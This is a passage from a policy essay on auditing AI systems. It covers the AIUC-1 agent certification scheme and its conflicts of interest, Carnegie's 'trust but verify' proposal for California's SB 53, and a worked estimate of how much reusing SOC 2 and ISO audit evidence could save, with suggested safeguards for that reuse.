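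The sellers are AIUC and the audit firms. Schellman (2026) announced in February that it was the first authorised auditor, and Coalfire (2026), a security assessment firm, received provisional accreditation in May. Sensiba received full accreditation by November, after AIUC watched it audit Cresta, a company that makes AI for customer service. Desai's firm therefore earns money from both parts of the offering, and the AICPA's members sell SOC 2 examinations.

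Reuse of existing audit work largely follows the overlaps in the crosswalk. Sensiba expects savings where AIUC-1 overlaps with ISO/IEC 42001, mainly in governance and data security. Fieldguide (2026), which makes audit software, already had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 Type 2 report when it obtained its AIUC-1 certificate. Neither company claims that a SOC 2 report shortens the adversarial testing.

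In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser notes that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. ISO certifiers are accredited by an outside body, but AIUC is not. The vendor chooses its auditor and, because AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", decides what to submit for certification. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers paid the agencies that rated them.

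AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money when a certified agent causes a loss. That incentive is real, and SOC 2 auditors have no direct equivalent, but it extends only to losses that the policies cover. An insurer would pay in full for a run of wrongful refunds. But if a certified system contributed to a mass-casualty attack, most of the harm would fall on people with no claim under the policy, and the policy's limit would cap what the insurer paid.

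AIUC-1 is also aimed at companies that build applications rather than frontier models. KPMG, which had one of its own agents certified, lists Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable among the other holders. An agent's refusal of a hostile prompt shows that the product's guardrails held, but not what the underlying model could do without them. The standard has a section on society, where severe misuse would naturally belong, but Zeltser warns that a vendor can meet some of that section's requirements with documents alone. A frontier version would need testers who draw out dangerous capabilities, and someone other than the scheme's owner to accredit those testers.

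Rule-writers can borrow the quarterly retest more easily than the rest. They should require developers to disclose the retest results because, as Zeltser points out, the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and a buyer has to ask separately for the latest retest.

### Carnegie's advice to California

SB 53 requires no audit, so in California the state itself would have to do much of the checking. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how that could work. It starts from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which gave the approach its name. The working group behind that report considered third-party risk assessments essential, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

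Under "trust but verify", companies design their own risk management because they hold most of the expertise, and they disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims about the risks and how well their safeguards work. Singer and colleagues say California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make capabilities grow much faster than officials can respond.

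Under this approach, a company can disclose a SOC 2 report or ISO certificate as part of its evidence, but the state still needs people who can check how much it proves. It also needs them to decide how detailed developers' frameworks should be, another early choice that Carnegie highlights. If a developer promises only "appropriate access controls" in its framework, almost any existing audit will seem to support it, but if it promises that no single employee can copy a full set of weights, an official can see at once whether a SOC 2 auditor tested that.

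Carnegie treats SB 53 partly as a way to produce evidence for later laws, which is a good reason to record how well reusing audits works. California could log which existing audits developers cite, for which duties, and whether later checks agreed. One member of the writing group has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports that SB 53 requires. These moves show how small the pool of experts is, but they don't discredit the advice.

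### What reuse would save

Suppose, using invented figures, that a frontier audit takes 1,000 hours and existing evidence bears on 300 of them. Relying on half of that evidence saves 150 hours. But reconciling the old evidence with the new duties takes 40 hours, because someone has to read the reports, match scopes and periods, and follow up on gaps. The net saving is 110 hours, or 11 percent.

| Change to the example | Hours saved | Share of the audit |
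|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 11% |
| Evidence bears on 20% of the work | 60 | 6% |
| Evidence bears on 40% of the work | 160 | 16% |
| Auditor can rely on 10% of the evidence | −10 | −1% |
| Auditor can rely on 90% of the evidence | 230 | 23% |
| Reconciling takes 20 hours | 130 | 13% |
| Reconciling takes 80 hours | 70 | 7% |
| Audit takes 500 hours in total | 35 | 7% |
| Audit takes 2,000 hours in total | 260 | 13% |

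The share of the earlier work that the auditor can rely on matters most. A 10 percent change in the overlap would change the saving just as much as the same change in reliance, but the wording of the law largely fixes the overlap before the audit starts. Reliance could be nearly complete or close to zero, depending on who did the earlier work and what it covered. Below about 13 percent reliance, reuse takes more time than it saves.

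Much of that uncertainty comes from the scope of the developer's SOC 2 report. Suppose the 300 hours divide equally between weight security and governance records, and the auditor can rely on 80 percent of the governance evidence. If the report leaves out the training clusters, the auditor can use none of it for weight security, and the net saving is 80 hours. If the developer adds the clusters to next year's examination and the auditor can rely on 60 percent of the new evidence, the saving rises to 170 hours. The developer would have to pay its SOC 2 auditor for the extra testing, which would offset part of the saving, but it would also get a regular check on its most valuable asset.

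Even perfect evidence that took no time to reconcile could save only 300 hours, because it doesn't apply to the other 700. Most of the hours saved would be accountants' hours. At $400 an hour, 110 hours come to $44,000, which is trivial for a developer with $500 million in revenue. Reusing audit evidence eases the shortage of people who can judge capability tests only if those people would otherwise be reading access logs.

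The saving could grow after the first year, reaching 135 hours in the second if reconciling the evidence then takes only 15 hours. That assumes the developer's systems have changed little, which is optimistic in this industry.

### Safeguards for reuse

A rule that allows reuse of existing audits should list the duties it applies to. Reasonable candidates are model weight security, internal governance, record-keeping and the procedural side of incident response. The rule should state that no SOC 2 report, ISO certificate or FedRAMP authorization counts towards assessing dangerous capabilities, setting thresholds or showing that safeguards against misuse work. Otherwise, an auditor may accept an ISO/IEC 42001 impact assessment as partial evidence that a developer has met those duties. The rule should also require documents that describe the auditor's tests. A SOC 2 Type 2 report does this,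 but an ISO certificate should be accepted only with the certifier's full audit report.

A frontier rule that incorporates an outside standard should also name the edition and set a date for reviewing that choice. If a statute simply says "SOC 2", a private body can alter a legal duty by editing its own document. Federal regulations that incorporate an outside standard have to name the edition for much the same reason. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) reports that the AICPA is revising the SOC 2 criteria and will take comments until 15 January 2027, so the criteria could change before Illinois's first audits in 2028.

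Retesting a sample lets the auditor check whether the borrowed evidence is reliable. The frontier auditor should choose which tests to repeat, not the developer. If one in ten of the borrowed results is wrong, repeating 20 of them will turn up at least one error about 88 percent of the time. In the budget above, repeating a tenth of the borrowed work would take about 15 hours and cut the saving from 110 hours to 95. When a retest fails, the auditor should stop relying on that group of controls and test them directly. Medicare accepts private accreditation of hospitals in place of a government inspection, but government surveyors have long reinspected a sample to see what the accreditors missed. A frontier regulator could likewise record the failure rate for each audit firm, which would expose a careless firm within a few years.

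The public should be able to see the scope of any existing audit that a developer uses to help meet frontier rules. A single page would be enough to list the systems covered, the period, the criteria and their edition, the auditor, the duties for which the frontier auditor relied on the report, and what the audit left out. Developers may object that this would help attackers, which is true of an exact list of servers. A line such as "training clusters: not examined" is a harder case, because it could help a thief decide where to look. The developer could keep such a line confidential for a short, fixed period while it closes the gap, provided that the regulator sees it immediately.

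Evidence should also expire both after a set time and after a major change, as in RAND's proposed FedRAMP extension. But developers release models so often that little evidence could be reused if all of it lapsed at each release, so the rule should list the changes that end the evidence for each control. Evidence on access to weights should lapse when the developer moves the weights to a new cluster or cloud supplier, replaces its login system or gives agents new permission to read them. It should also lapse when an incident shows that the control failed. It should remain valid when a new model runs on the same systems under the same permissions, though the model would need fresh capability tests. The developer shouldn't be the only judge of whether a change is major, so the rule should require it to notify the frontier auditor of every listed change and let the auditor decide what to test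 again.
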